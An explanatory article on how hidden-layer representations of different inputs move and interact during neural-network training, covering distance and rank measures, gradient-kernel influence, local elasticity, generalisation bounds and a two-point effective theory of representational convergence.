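# How hidden-layer representations of different inputs move and interact during neural-network training

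## What is a hidden representation, and how is its movement measured?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each one produces a list of numbers for every input, and that list is the input's hidden representation at that layer. These representations change during training. Two photographs with very different representations at the start may end up with nearly identical ones, while those of two other photographs become less alike. The network uses the same adjustable numbers to process every input, so a change that improves the output for one input usually shifts the representations of others as well. Researchers study these shifts because they relate to how well a network handles inputs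 outside its training data and how much it retains of what it learned earlier as it learns new things.

### Layers, weights and training

A layer consists of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose an input consists of the numbers 3 and 1. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes 3 − 1 = 2. A neuron with weights −1 and 2 computes −3 + 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Together the two neurons have turned the input (3, 1) into the vector (2, 0). Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, write the general rule as

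h⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector that layer l produces, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of that layer's weights, σ is the nonlinear function and h⁽⁰⁾ is the input itself. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a representation is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

The weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. *When Representations Align* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) uses a standard loss, half the squared difference between the network's output and the target, averaged over the dataset. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly (the gradient). It then multiplies this rate by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

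The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and its output is w times the input. If w = 1, the input is 2 and the target is 6, then the output is 2 and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. The gradient is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a step with learning rate 0.1 raises the weight to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Practical training repeats such steps many thousands of times, and each step updates all the network's weights at once.

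Van Rossem and Saxe study a hidden layer by splitting the network into two parts. The encoder, which is everything from the input up to and including that layer, maps each input to a point in the hidden space. The decoder, which is everything after that layer, maps each point to an output. (These names refer only to the two sides of the split, which can be made at any hidden layer, and not to the encoder and decoder components built into some architectures.) Training can therefore correct a wrong output by changing the output the decoder assigns to a point or by changing the encoder so that it moves the point.

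Each layer of a language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or fragment of a word), so researchers must also choose how to represent a whole sequence. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use the last token's vector.

### Distances between inputs

Representational distance is the Euclidean distance between the representations of two inputs at the same layer and the same moment of training. To compute it, we subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them and take the square root. For example, a hidden layer with two neurons might receive three images of handwritten digits, where A and B are threes and C is an eight.

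| Image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A (a three) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| B (a three) | (4, 5) | (2, 5) |
| C (an eight) | (1, 3) | (6, 1) |

At the start, A happens to lie nearer to the eight than to the other example of a three, but training reverses this. The last two columns below show each distance divided by the average of the three distances at the same point in training.

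| Pair | Distance before | Distance after | Normalised before | Normalised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| B and C | 3.61 | 5.66 | 1.02 | 1.46 |

The two threes have moved closer together, and A and C have moved apart. If A and B had reached exactly the same point, the distance between them would be zero and they would have merged. In neural collapse, a pattern seen late in training, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point.

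For larger sets of inputs, researchers put all the pairwise distances in a square table with one row and one column per input. Neuroscientists call this table a representational dissimilarity matrix and use it to compare patterns of brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes its basic form as symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself. A hundred inputs give 4,950 distinct pairs. The tables also make it possible to compare very different systems. Comparing raw activity would require matching the neurons in one system to those in the other, and *Representational geometry* (2013) points out that comparing the tables does not.

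Taylor and Ying's teaching notebook, *Generalization and representational geometry*, fills such a table with correlation distance instead of Euclidean distance. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between two activity vectors, so it is zero when one vector is exactly twice the other, even though their Euclidean distance is not. Whether two representations have "converged" therefore depends on which distance is used.

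### What should count as movement?

The table of distances doesn't show where the points are. Image A moved 3.16 units during training, and if B and C had moved the same distance in the same direction, no entry in the table would have changed. The table doesn't show rotation either. Rotating the three trained points by 45 degrees about the origin moves them to about (−1.41, 4.24), (−2.12, 4.95) and (3.54, 4.95), which changes every coordinate but none of the distances between them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists shifts, rotations, reflections and any reordering of the neurons as the changes that preserve Euclidean distances.

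There is good reason to disregard rotation, because a network's final orientation is largely an accident of its starting weights. The usual random starting weights favour no orientation of the hidden space, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that in this case rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training courses unchanged. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes separately trained networks as using incompatible coordinate systems for this sort of reason. Distances, unlike coordinates, can be averaged over many runs. Van Rossem and Saxe average them over 50 trainings of the same network, using the first 100 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

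If every activation doubles and the next layer's weights halve, all distances between representations double but the network's output stays the same. A general rise in distances may therefore reflect only larger weights in the encoder. Normalising the distances removes this effect. In the digit example, the distance between B and C grows by 57 per cent in raw terms and by 43 per cent relative to the average.

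A more elaborate normalised measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. It subtracts each neuron's average activity, then compares two tables of dot products between inputs (another measure of how alike two vectors are). The score reaches 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. Comparing the three digits before and after training gives a score of 0.18. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) reports CKA between checkpoints, or saved copies of a network from different points in training, for an encoder trained on small colour photographs. Similarity to the initial encoder had fallen to 0.46 after 50,000 steps, while neighbouring checkpoints from step 30,000 onward stayed above 0.95. Most of the rearrangement had therefore happened by step 30,000, though a single score does not show which inputs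 moved.

Normalisation hides uniform changes in scale. If training drew every pair together by the same factor, the raw distances would shrink but the normalised ones would stay the same. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts the raw distance, including its scale.

Kornblith and colleagues argue against going further and ignoring every linear change that the decoder could undo, including unequal stretching of different directions. Gradient descent is sensitive to such stretching, since it learns faster along directions in which the data vary more. They also prove that a measure that ignores all these changes gives the same score to all representations of full rank once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In the digits example, such a measure would show no movement between the two columns of the first table, because stretching, rotating and shifting can turn any triangle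 into any other.

### Effective rank

Distances concern pairs. Effective rank summarises the whole set of representations by asking how many directions they occupy. Put the representations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, and for each direction a singular value, which measures how far the rows extend along it. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and define

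effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Two equal singular values give shares of 0.5 and 0.5, an entropy of ln 2 and an effective rank of exactly 2. Singular values in the ratio 9 to 1 give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of about 0.325 and an effective rank of about 1.38. The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is 2 in both cases. Rotation and overall scaling don't change the effective rank.

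Unfortunately, authors normalise different things under the same name. *RankMe* (2022), which uses effective rank to judge networks trained without labels, keeps Roy and Vetterli's formula, and so do Gowda and Mittal. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) squares them as well. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives the name to the participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, where the shares again come from squared singular values. Squaring exaggerates the lead of the largest direction, as the 9-to-1 case shows:

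| Formula | Value for singular values 9 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the singular values | 1.38 |
| Entropy of the squared singular values | 1.07 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 |

Centring, which means subtracting the average representation first, matters even more. The molecule paper does this, whereas Gowda and Mittal's formula uses the activations as they are. For the three digits, using Roy and Vetterli's entropy, the centred measure falls from 1.67 to 1.41 during training because the triangle becomes long and thin. The uncentred measure rises from 1.45 to 1.91 because the threes and the eight now lie in quite different directions from the origin. The same movement therefore counts as compression with centring and as expansion without it. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula and the same centring.

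### Training time and depth, inputs and features

In this literature, "movement" can also mean the change in an input's vector from layer to layer at a single moment of training. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, model the tokens inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as particles on a sphere that attract or repel one another. Time in their equations stands for depth in the network, so the particles can form clusters without any training step. Movement over training is instead the change in an input's vector at a fixed layer as the weights change.

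Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, makes the same distinction between the path through the layers and the path of one layer through training, and measures the second by its length and its tortuosity, or indirectness. Some measurements mix the two. Gowda and Mittal's main statistic for their synthetic experiments is the lowest rank in any layer at each checkpoint, so the values at epochs 10 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) may come from different layers. A change in this statistic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any one layer's representations moved by that amount.

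A representation also differs from a feature. In the matrix of activations, a row is the representation of one input across all the neurons, and a column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. A feature is what a neuron, or a direction that combines several neurons, responds to. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that the columns together determine the distances between inputs, but different sets of columns can give the same distances. After training, the second neuron in the digit example responds to A, B and C with 4, 5 and 1, which separates the eight from the threes. After the 45-degree turn it responds with 4.24, 4.95 and 4.95, so only the first neuron now distinguishes B from C. The turn leaves the distances unchanged, so they can show that a network has come to separate threes from eights, but not which neurons separate them.

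## Why does training on one input change the response to another?

A training step on one input can change the outputs for others because they share weights, as in the one-weight network described earlier. The step on the input 2 raised the weight from 1 to 1.8, which changed the output for the input 5 from 5 to 9 and the output for −3 from −3 to −5.4. In a network with many weights, the size of this effect varies between pairs of inputs, depending on how much their outputs rely on the same weights.

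### The effect of one step

Let f(x) be the output for input x. For each weight there is a rate at which f(x) would change if that weight grew slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient of the output, ∇f(x). The error signal at x, ∂L/∂f, is the rate at which the loss L would rise if the output rose. For the squared loss it is simply the output minus the target. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss, so a step on x with learning rate η changes the list of weights w by

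Δw = −η · (∂L/∂f) · ∇f(x).

To find the effect on another input x′, multiply each weight's change by the rate at which f(x′) responds to that weight, and add up the results. For a small step this gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (∂L/∂f) · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) derives the formula this way. K is the gradient kernel, the dot product of the two outputs' gradients. In the one-weight network, ∇f(x) is x, so K(2, 5) = 10. The error signal at input 2 was −4, so the formula gives −0.1 × (−4) × 10 = 4, which is the rise from 5 to 9.

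The two outputs move in the same direction if the kernel is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. The formula doesn't include the target for x′, so the change may make the prediction for x′ better or worse. In an example with handwritten digits from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one step on an image of a 4 changes a classifier's prediction for a 9 more than its prediction for a 0, which hardly changes. The step pushes probability towards the label 4, which is the wrong answer for the 9.

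Domingos published a formula in 2020 that adds up these effects over a whole training run. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, state it for very small steps and extend it to the noisier methods used in practice. If there are N training inputs x₁, …, x_N, the final output for any input x is

f(x) at the end = f(x) at the start − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) · (∂L/∂f at xₙ) dt,

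where the integral runs over training time. If the kernel between x and every training input stayed at zero throughout, x would keep the output it had before training.

### From outputs to hidden representations

The same reasoning gives the movement of a hidden representation h(x′). Let J(x) be the table of rates at which each hidden neuron's activity for x responds to each weight in the encoder. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to h(x), with one number per hidden neuron. A step on x then moves the representation of x′ by

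Δh(x′) ≈ −η · J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g(x).

The product J(x′) J(x)ᵀ takes the place of the kernel and has one row and one column per hidden neuron. The decoder's weights affect g(x), which sets the direction in which the step pushes h(x), but they do not appear in J because h depends only on the encoder.

A network with two weights shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose the hidden activity is h = wx and the output is f = ah. The kernel is then

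K(x, x′) = a²xx′ + w²xx′.

The first term comes from updating the encoder weight w, which moves h(x′). The second term, h(x)h(x′), comes from updating the decoder weight a, which changes the output for x′ without moving its representation. Most experiments measure outputs or losses, so a strong effect on x′ does not prove that its representation moved. Van Rossem and Saxe's two-point theory, discussed next, describes how the representations themselves move.

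### Shared neurons in a ReLU network

He and Su work out the kernel for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. Its first-layer weights are random draws from a normal distribution, its output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1, and the layer is very wide. Each input carries an extra entry of 1, which gives every neuron a bias, a weight that shifts its sum by the same amount for all inputs. Under these conditions the change at x′ relative to the change at x is approximately

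Δf(x′) / Δf(x) ≈ (x · x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1) × (neurons active for both) / (neurons active for x).

The learning rate and the error signal cancel. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, the second factor disappears, leaving only the dot product of the inputs.

With the extra entry, the inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1) become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and the squared length of the first is 2, so the relative effect in a linear network is 1/2. For random weights, the share of x's active neurons that are also active for x′ is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the extended inputs. Here θ is 60°, so the share is 2/3 and the relative effect in the ReLU network is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The table adds two more inputs.

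| x′ | Linear network | Angle | Share of neurons in common | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 60° | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| (−2, 0) | −0.50 | 108° | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| (5, 0) | 3.00 | 34° | 0.81 | 2.44 |

ReLU weakens the effect in every row, most of all where the two inputs share the fewest active neurons. The last row shows that the effect does not always shrink with distance. Although (5, 0) is far from (1, 0), its output changes more than twice as much as the output for (1, 0) itself, because long inputs have large gradients. He and Su suggest normalising the data as one way to make the effect depend more closely on distance, since this evens out the sizes of the gradients.

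Since the output weights are fixed, training on x affects the output for x′ only by changing the hidden layer. A neuron that is active for both inputs changes its response to x′ in proportion to x · x′ + 1, while a neuron that is inactive for either input does not change h(x′).

### Local elasticity in experiments

He and Su call a classifier locally elastic if a training step on an input x changes its predictions for similar inputs more than for dissimilar ones, with the effect fading gradually as similarity falls. Their main measure is the relative change, |Δf(x′)| / |Δf(x)|, which divides the change in the prediction for another input x′ by the change for x.

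The first tests of the idea used artificial data in three dimensions. One dataset has two closed curves winding around a torus, one for each class. The other has two box-shaped surfaces, one inside the other. The tests compared the relative change during training for pairs of points from the same class with the distance between them along the curve or surface. In ReLU networks the correlations were −0.97 for the torus and −0.92 for the boxes, while linear networks of the same size gave −0.48 and −0.14. A network with a smoother nonlinearity, the sigmoid, reached −0.99 on the torus, so the effect does not depend on neurons switching off completely. Both points in each pair had the same label, so these correlations reflect position and do not measure any effect of class.

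For photographs, He and Su used ResNet-152, a network already trained on the ImageNet collection. They took single training steps on 50 images of tabby cats and measured how other predictions changed using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Predictions for 25 tiger cats changed significantly more than those for 25 warplanes (p = 0.0007). In one example, the divergence was 0.03 for the tiger cat and 0.002 for the warplane, although the warplane's pixels were closer to the tabby's. But when the changes were divided by the change in the tabby's own prediction, the average was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). A few steps that barely changed the tabby's prediction could explain this, because dividing by a very small number inflates the ratio.

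*Neurashed* (Su, 2021) explains the pattern through shared features. In its simplified model of a network, each image activates a pathway of features, and training strengthens the features on that pathway. Leopards and tigers share much of their pathway, so a training step on a leopard image affects the network's response to tigers more than its response to brown bears. The model extends the idea of shared active neurons to many layers, but it assumes this sharing rather than deriving it from the weights of a real network.

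He and Su also ran a stricter test, based on clustering. For the digits 5 and 8, they gave 1,000 images of fives and eights the same label, so the labels did not distinguish the two digits, and trained a network to tell them from 1,000 images of threes and nines. They recorded how each training step on a five or an eight changed the outputs for the rest of that group. If the network is locally elastic, a step on a five should mostly affect other fives, and a standard clustering method should be able to separate the fives from the eights using these changes, with better than the roughly 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing.

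He and Su chose the six pairs that are hardest for ordinary clustering. The table below gives the accuracy for three of them and the average for all six. All rows except the first use the squared loss and estimate the gradient kernel by dividing each output change by the learning rate and the error signal.

| Method | 5 and 8 | 5 and 9 | 3 and 8 | Average of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the pixels | 50.4 | 56.3 | 76.5 | 60.4 |
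| Linear network | 50.1 | 56.3 | 76.1 | 60.5 |
| ReLU network, random starting weights | 50.4 | 56.6 | 75.9 | 60.4 |
| ReLU network, already trained | 71.0 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| Convolutional network, already trained | 64.1 | 97.6 | 87.4 | 80.9 |

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gains were much smaller. He and Su tried four versions of the method on each of six pairs of classes. The best version for each pair scored between 53.5 and 63.0 per cent, 0.5 to 6.7 points above the best linear version. Accuracy also depended heavily on the contrasting images. Using relative change as the measure, the method separated the digits five and eight with 75.9 per cent accuracy when the contrast was threes and nines, but it did not exceed 61 per cent with any of five other contrasts. The test shows that influence can carry information about classes the network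 was never trained to tell apart, though it does so unevenly.

### How training changes the kernel

In the clustering table, the ReLU network with random starting weights does no better than the pixels. The useful structure appears only after training, so the kernel itself must have changed. The two-weight example shows how this is possible, since its kernel contains a² and w², and training alters both. (In lazy training the kernel stays almost constant, a case that depends on the starting weights.)

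Chen, He and Su (2020), in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that a kernel fixed before training cannot suit every task. In their example, one photograph shows a dog with a chair and another shows a dog with a bench. If the task is to tell dogs from cats, a training step on the first photograph should move the network's output for the second in the same direction, so the kernel's value for the pair should be close to 1 on a normalised scale. If the task is to tell benches from chairs, the value should be close to −1. A kernel computed without the labels has the same value for both tasks. It may still fit the training data perfectly, so the problem is how it handles new images.

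The labels enter the kernel through the errors. Chen and colleagues use a set of equations by Huang and Yau in which the kernel of x and x′ changes at the rate

dK(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K₃(x, x′, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where n is the number of training inputs, yᵢ is the target for xᵢ and K₃ is a similar quantity for three inputs. Every training error therefore affects how strongly each pair of inputs interacts, and different labels produce different errors.

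Chen and colleagues measured the result by averaging the normalised kernel over pairs of inputs from the same class and over pairs from different classes, then dividing the first average by the sum of the two. A value of 50 per cent means that the two averages are equal. In a wide two-layer network, training raised this figure for all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For frogs and ships it rose from 58.4 to 72.0 per cent, so the average kernel within a class went from 1.4 to 2.6 times the average between classes. The final figure was almost the same, at 71.5 per cent, when one image in each pair came from the test set, so the structure extends to images that the network has not trained on.

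Chen and colleagues also built a label-aware kernel by adding a term to the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network. The term estimates from the training data whether two images belong to the same class. On ten-class CIFAR-10 tasks, it raised average accuracy from 52.4 to 54.4 per cent, closing nearly half of the gap to the corresponding convolutional network, which reached 56.6 per cent. With 2,000 training images, the label-aware kernel was more accurate than the network, at 46.3 per cent compared with 45.3. With 20,000 it was less accurate, at 61.6 per cent compared with 68.2, which suggests that one simple correction captures only part of what the network learns from more data.

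*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tracked this structure as image classifiers trained, using the ratio of the KL divergences at x′ and x, averaged over 20 images per class. The classifiers became more selective, mainly because a step's effect on other classes fell during training, while its effect on other images of the same class stayed fairly steady. He and Su's original ratio did not show this separation clearly. The KL ratio may show it more clearly partly because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, which exaggerates contrasts.

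Their regression experiment gave the opposite result. A five-layer network learned to add up the absolute values of 50 random numbers. The relative change between inputs started low, rose quickly while the error was falling fastest, and then stayed high. Dan and colleagues call these the elastic and inelastic phases. So training doesn't make every network more local, and the results for classifiers may be partly due to classes being separate groups. Dan and colleagues also prove that when the loss penalizes large weights, the measure can change during training even in a linear model with fixed features, whose kernel is constant. This is a weakness of the measure, but their regression experiment used no such penalty.

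Guo and colleagues tracked how the kernel changed as a network learned to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. For several chosen points, they found the 100 nearest training points, first by ordinary distance and then by the normalised gradient kernel. The neighbours by ordinary distance came from both classes, while the kernel neighbours increasingly shared the chosen point's label as training went on. With 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the kernel values showed no clear class pattern at the start of training, but by the end they were high within each class and close to zero between classes.

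A kernel shaped by the training data may help little on other data. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a digit classifier and then gave it letters. The kernel between the letters and the digits was uniformly low and showed no class structure. A small regression network illustrates one cause. Its training inputs ran from 0 to 1.98, but one of its six ReLU neurons was active only for inputs above 2. Because that neuron was never active during training, its bias never changed, and the network's test error stayed higher than that of a network whose neurons all took part in training.

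### Generalisation bounds

Local elasticity also gives a way to bound the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its average loss on new data. The classical approach is to bound how much the loss on any example z can change when training is repeated without one training example z′. If this change is always small, the network cannot depend heavily on any single training example, and the gap must be small too. This property, called uniform stability, sets one limit for all pairs of z and z′, so the most sensitive pair determines the bound.

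Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, let the limit depend on the pair. With m training examples, they require that leaving out z′ changes the loss on z by at most β(z′, z)/m. For each z′, take the average of β(z′, z) over all possible z, and let S be the largest of these averages. Let M be the largest possible loss and ε any positive number. For large enough m, with probability at least 1 − δ,

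gap ≤ 2S/m + 2(2S + ε + M) √(2 ln(2/δ) / m).

The classical bound has B, the largest value of β for any pair, in place of the average:

gap ≤ 2B/m + (4B + M) √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

If training examples mostly affect similar examples, S can be far smaller than B. Deng and colleagues estimated both for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that the worst case was 153 times the average. Leaving out an image of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. A linear model did not show this class pattern. These figures measure changes in loss, so they depend on the error signals as well as the kernel, and the error signals of two images with the same label tend to point in similar directions.

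The new bound can be larger even though S is smaller, because its formula has larger constants. Ignoring ε, the 1/m terms and the slight difference between the logarithms, the new bound is tighter only when B exceeds 2S + ¾M. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that M is typically very large for neural networks. Their theorem also assumes that β is bounded and varies smoothly with the omitted example, and that its size does not depend on m.

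Dan and colleagues object that the analysis relies on convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Deng and colleagues do prove a version of the stability property for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to shrink at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. Their estimates of S and B come from a simpler setting, in which every layer except the last was already trained and held fixed. The hidden representations therefore could not move, and all the influence between images passed through the decoder.

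## When do two representations move together, and when do they move apart?

Two nearby representations usually move together if their inputs have the same target output and apart if the targets differ. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this with an effective theory, a simplified model that describes how the representations move without tracking the network's individual weights. The theory predicts how the distance between two representations changes during training, and what the final distance is, from their starting state and two fitted constants. It also gives conditions under which the representations of two inputs with the same target stay apart.

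### Why the targets matter

Suppose a network gives the right output for image A, a handwritten three, and the wrong output for image B, another three. Training can correct the output for B by changing the decoder or by moving B's hidden representation towards A's, and gradient descent does both at once. Moving the representation works because the decoder is continuous, so representations close to A's give outputs close to the one for A.

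Now suppose image C is an eight with the same representation as A. The decoder gives both images the same output, so at least one output is wrong. Changing the decoder cannot make both outputs right, so the encoder has to separate the two representations.

Both effects depend on how close A and B are. If they are far apart, the decoder can learn the right output at each point separately, so there is little reason for B to move. Van Rossem and Saxe cite local elasticity as a reason to expect interactions between similar inputs to matter most, and they model one close pair at a time.

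### Replacing the network with two linear maps

A large enough nonlinear network can approximate any smooth function. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore treat the encoder and the decoder as arbitrary smooth functions, which should make the theory apply to many architectures. But gradient descent changes weights, so a theory without weights has no rule for how the functions change.

They get round this by considering only two inputs whose representations are close. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly straight, so a linear map around the midpoint of the pair can replace it. Write x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for their representations, f₁ and f₂ for the network's outputs and y₁ and y₂ for the targets. Then

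h₂ − h₁ ≈ D_h (x₂ − x₁)

f₂ − f₁ ≈ D_y (h₂ − h₁)

where D_h is a table of the rates at which the hidden activities change with the input, and D_y is the same for the outputs and the hidden activities. If there is only one input number, one hidden neuron and one output, both tables are single slopes. With slopes of 0.5 and 3, inputs that are 2 apart have representations 1 apart and outputs 3 apart.

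The central assumption is that gradient descent acts directly on D_h, on D_y and on the pair's average output, each with its own effective learning rate. These rates are constants that represent the combined effect of the architecture, including the number of layers and the type of neuron. The resulting equations are the same as those for a linear network with two layers, a bias and a separate learning rate for each layer, much like the two-weight network in the previous section. Van Rossem and Saxe use them only to describe how one pair behaves locally, so the network as a whole can still be nonlinear.

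With the squared loss, the error for the pair splits into two parts:

L = ½ ‖average output − average target‖² + ⅛ ‖(f₂ − f₁) − (y₂ − y₁)‖².

The average output approaches the average target exponentially, but this doesn't affect the distance between the representations. That distance depends only on the error in the difference between the two outputs.

### The three quantities that remain

Van Rossem and Saxe add one more restriction, which is that the line from h₁ to h₂ can lengthen or shrink but cannot turn. Three numbers then describe the state of the pair:

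- the representational distance, H = ‖h₂ − h₁‖
- the prediction difference, P = ‖f₂ − f₁‖
- the output alignment, q = P² − (f₂ − f₁) · (y₂ − y₁), which compares the difference between the outputs with the difference between the targets.

Two more numbers stay fixed during training, the input distance X = ‖x₂ − x₁‖ and the target distance T = ‖y₂ − y₁‖. If η_h and η_y are the effective learning rates of the encoder and the decoder, the equations are

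d(H²)/dt = −η_h X² q

d(P²)/dt = −q (η_y H² + η_h X² P²/H²)

dq/dt = −½ η_y (3q − P² + T²) H² − ½ η_h X² (P² + q) q/H².

The sign of q in the first equation determines the direction of movement. The representations move together when q is positive and apart when it is negative. If the output is a single number, q is the output difference multiplied by the amount by which it exceeds the target difference, as in these four cases:

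| Target difference | Output difference | q | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | together |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.16 | apart |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | together |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.24 | together |

In the first row the targets are equal, so q is P², which is never negative. The distance between two inputs with the same target therefore never grows in this theory. In the second row the outputs differ in the right direction but by too little, and the representations separate. The last two rows are exceptions to the simple rule, because the representations approach each other even though the targets differ. In the third row the outputs are too far apart. In the fourth they are in the wrong order, so bringing the representations closer reduces the error. This pair separates only after either the decoder's slope or the order of the two representations has reversed.

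### Deriving the final distance

The ratio H/X measures how much the encoder stretches the gap between the two inputs, and P/H is the decoder's slope between the two representations. From the equations above, the squares of both ratios change in proportion to q:

d(H²/X²)/dt = −η_h q

d(P²/H²)/dt = −η_y q.

Dividing the first line by η_h and the second by η_y makes their right-hand sides equal. The difference

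(1/η_h) H²/X² − (1/η_y) P²/H²

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. The encoder's stretch and the decoder's slope grow or shrink together, and the starting weights fix the gap between these two terms.

Multiplying this difference by η_h X² gives a constant in units of squared distance. Van Rossem and Saxe call it A_high:

A_high = H₀² − (η_h/η_y) X² P₀²/H₀²

where H₀ and P₀ are the values at the start of training. For inputs with different targets, training ends when the output difference matches the target difference, so P = T. Putting this into the conserved quantity gives H² − A_low²/H² = A_high, where

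A_low = √(η_h/η_y) · X · T.

Multiplying by H² turns this into a quadratic equation for H²,

H⁴ − A_high H² − A_low² = 0,

and its only solution that is not negative is

final H² = ½ A_high + √(¼ A_high² + A_low²).

If the targets are equal, the same formula gives the final distance. When the targets differ, a distance of zero is also a stationary point of the equations, but it is unstable because there is always a direction in which a small disturbance grows.

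In the simplest case, A_high = 0, the inputs are one unit apart and the effective learning rates are equal, so the formula reduces to H² = T. Targets one unit apart give a final squared distance of 1, and equal targets give 0, so the representations merge. Suppose the stretch and the slope both start at 0.5, so that the outputs differ by 0.25. If the targets are one unit apart, then q = 0.0625 − 0.25 = −0.1875, and the stretch and the slope both grow until they reach 1, when the outputs differ by as much as the targets. If the targets are equal, then q = 0.0625, and both shrink towards zero.

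The final distance between two representations also depends on how fast the encoder learns relative to the decoder. If the encoder's effective learning rate is four times the decoder's and A_high is still 0, the final squared distance for targets one unit apart doubles to 2. Because the representations are further apart, the decoder can produce the same difference in outputs with a gentler slope.

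The formula contains the starting state because correct outputs alone do not determine the distance. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function while their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. For example, adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero can change the representations without changing any output. If two inputs' representations had merged, and the new neuron responds with 0 to one input and 3 to the other, the representations are now three units apart. Predicting the distance therefore requires following training from a particular starting state.

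### When inputs with the same target stay apart

When the two targets are equal, A_low is zero and the result depends on the sign of A_high. The table gives the final squared distances for inputs that are one unit apart, assuming equal effective learning rates.

| A_high | Equal targets | Targets one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 |

A positive A_high means that the encoder's stretch is large at the start compared with the decoder's slope. The decoder then becomes flat between the two points before they meet. Both points receive the same correct output, the error disappears, and with it the reason to move. (Whether A_high or A_low dominates depends mainly on the size of the initial weights, the subject of the next section.)

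For equal targets the equations have an exact solution when A_high is not zero:

H²(t) = A_high / (1 + (A_high/H₀² − 1) exp(−η_y A_high t)).

The time two representations take to merge can vary greatly. For inputs one unit apart, with both effective learning rates equal to 1 and a starting squared distance of 0.25 between the representations, the squared distance falls to 0.01 after about 3 units of time if A_high is −1. If A_high is 0, the same fall takes 96 units, because the distance shrinks as a power of time instead of exponentially. The representations do not coincide exactly in finite time in either case.

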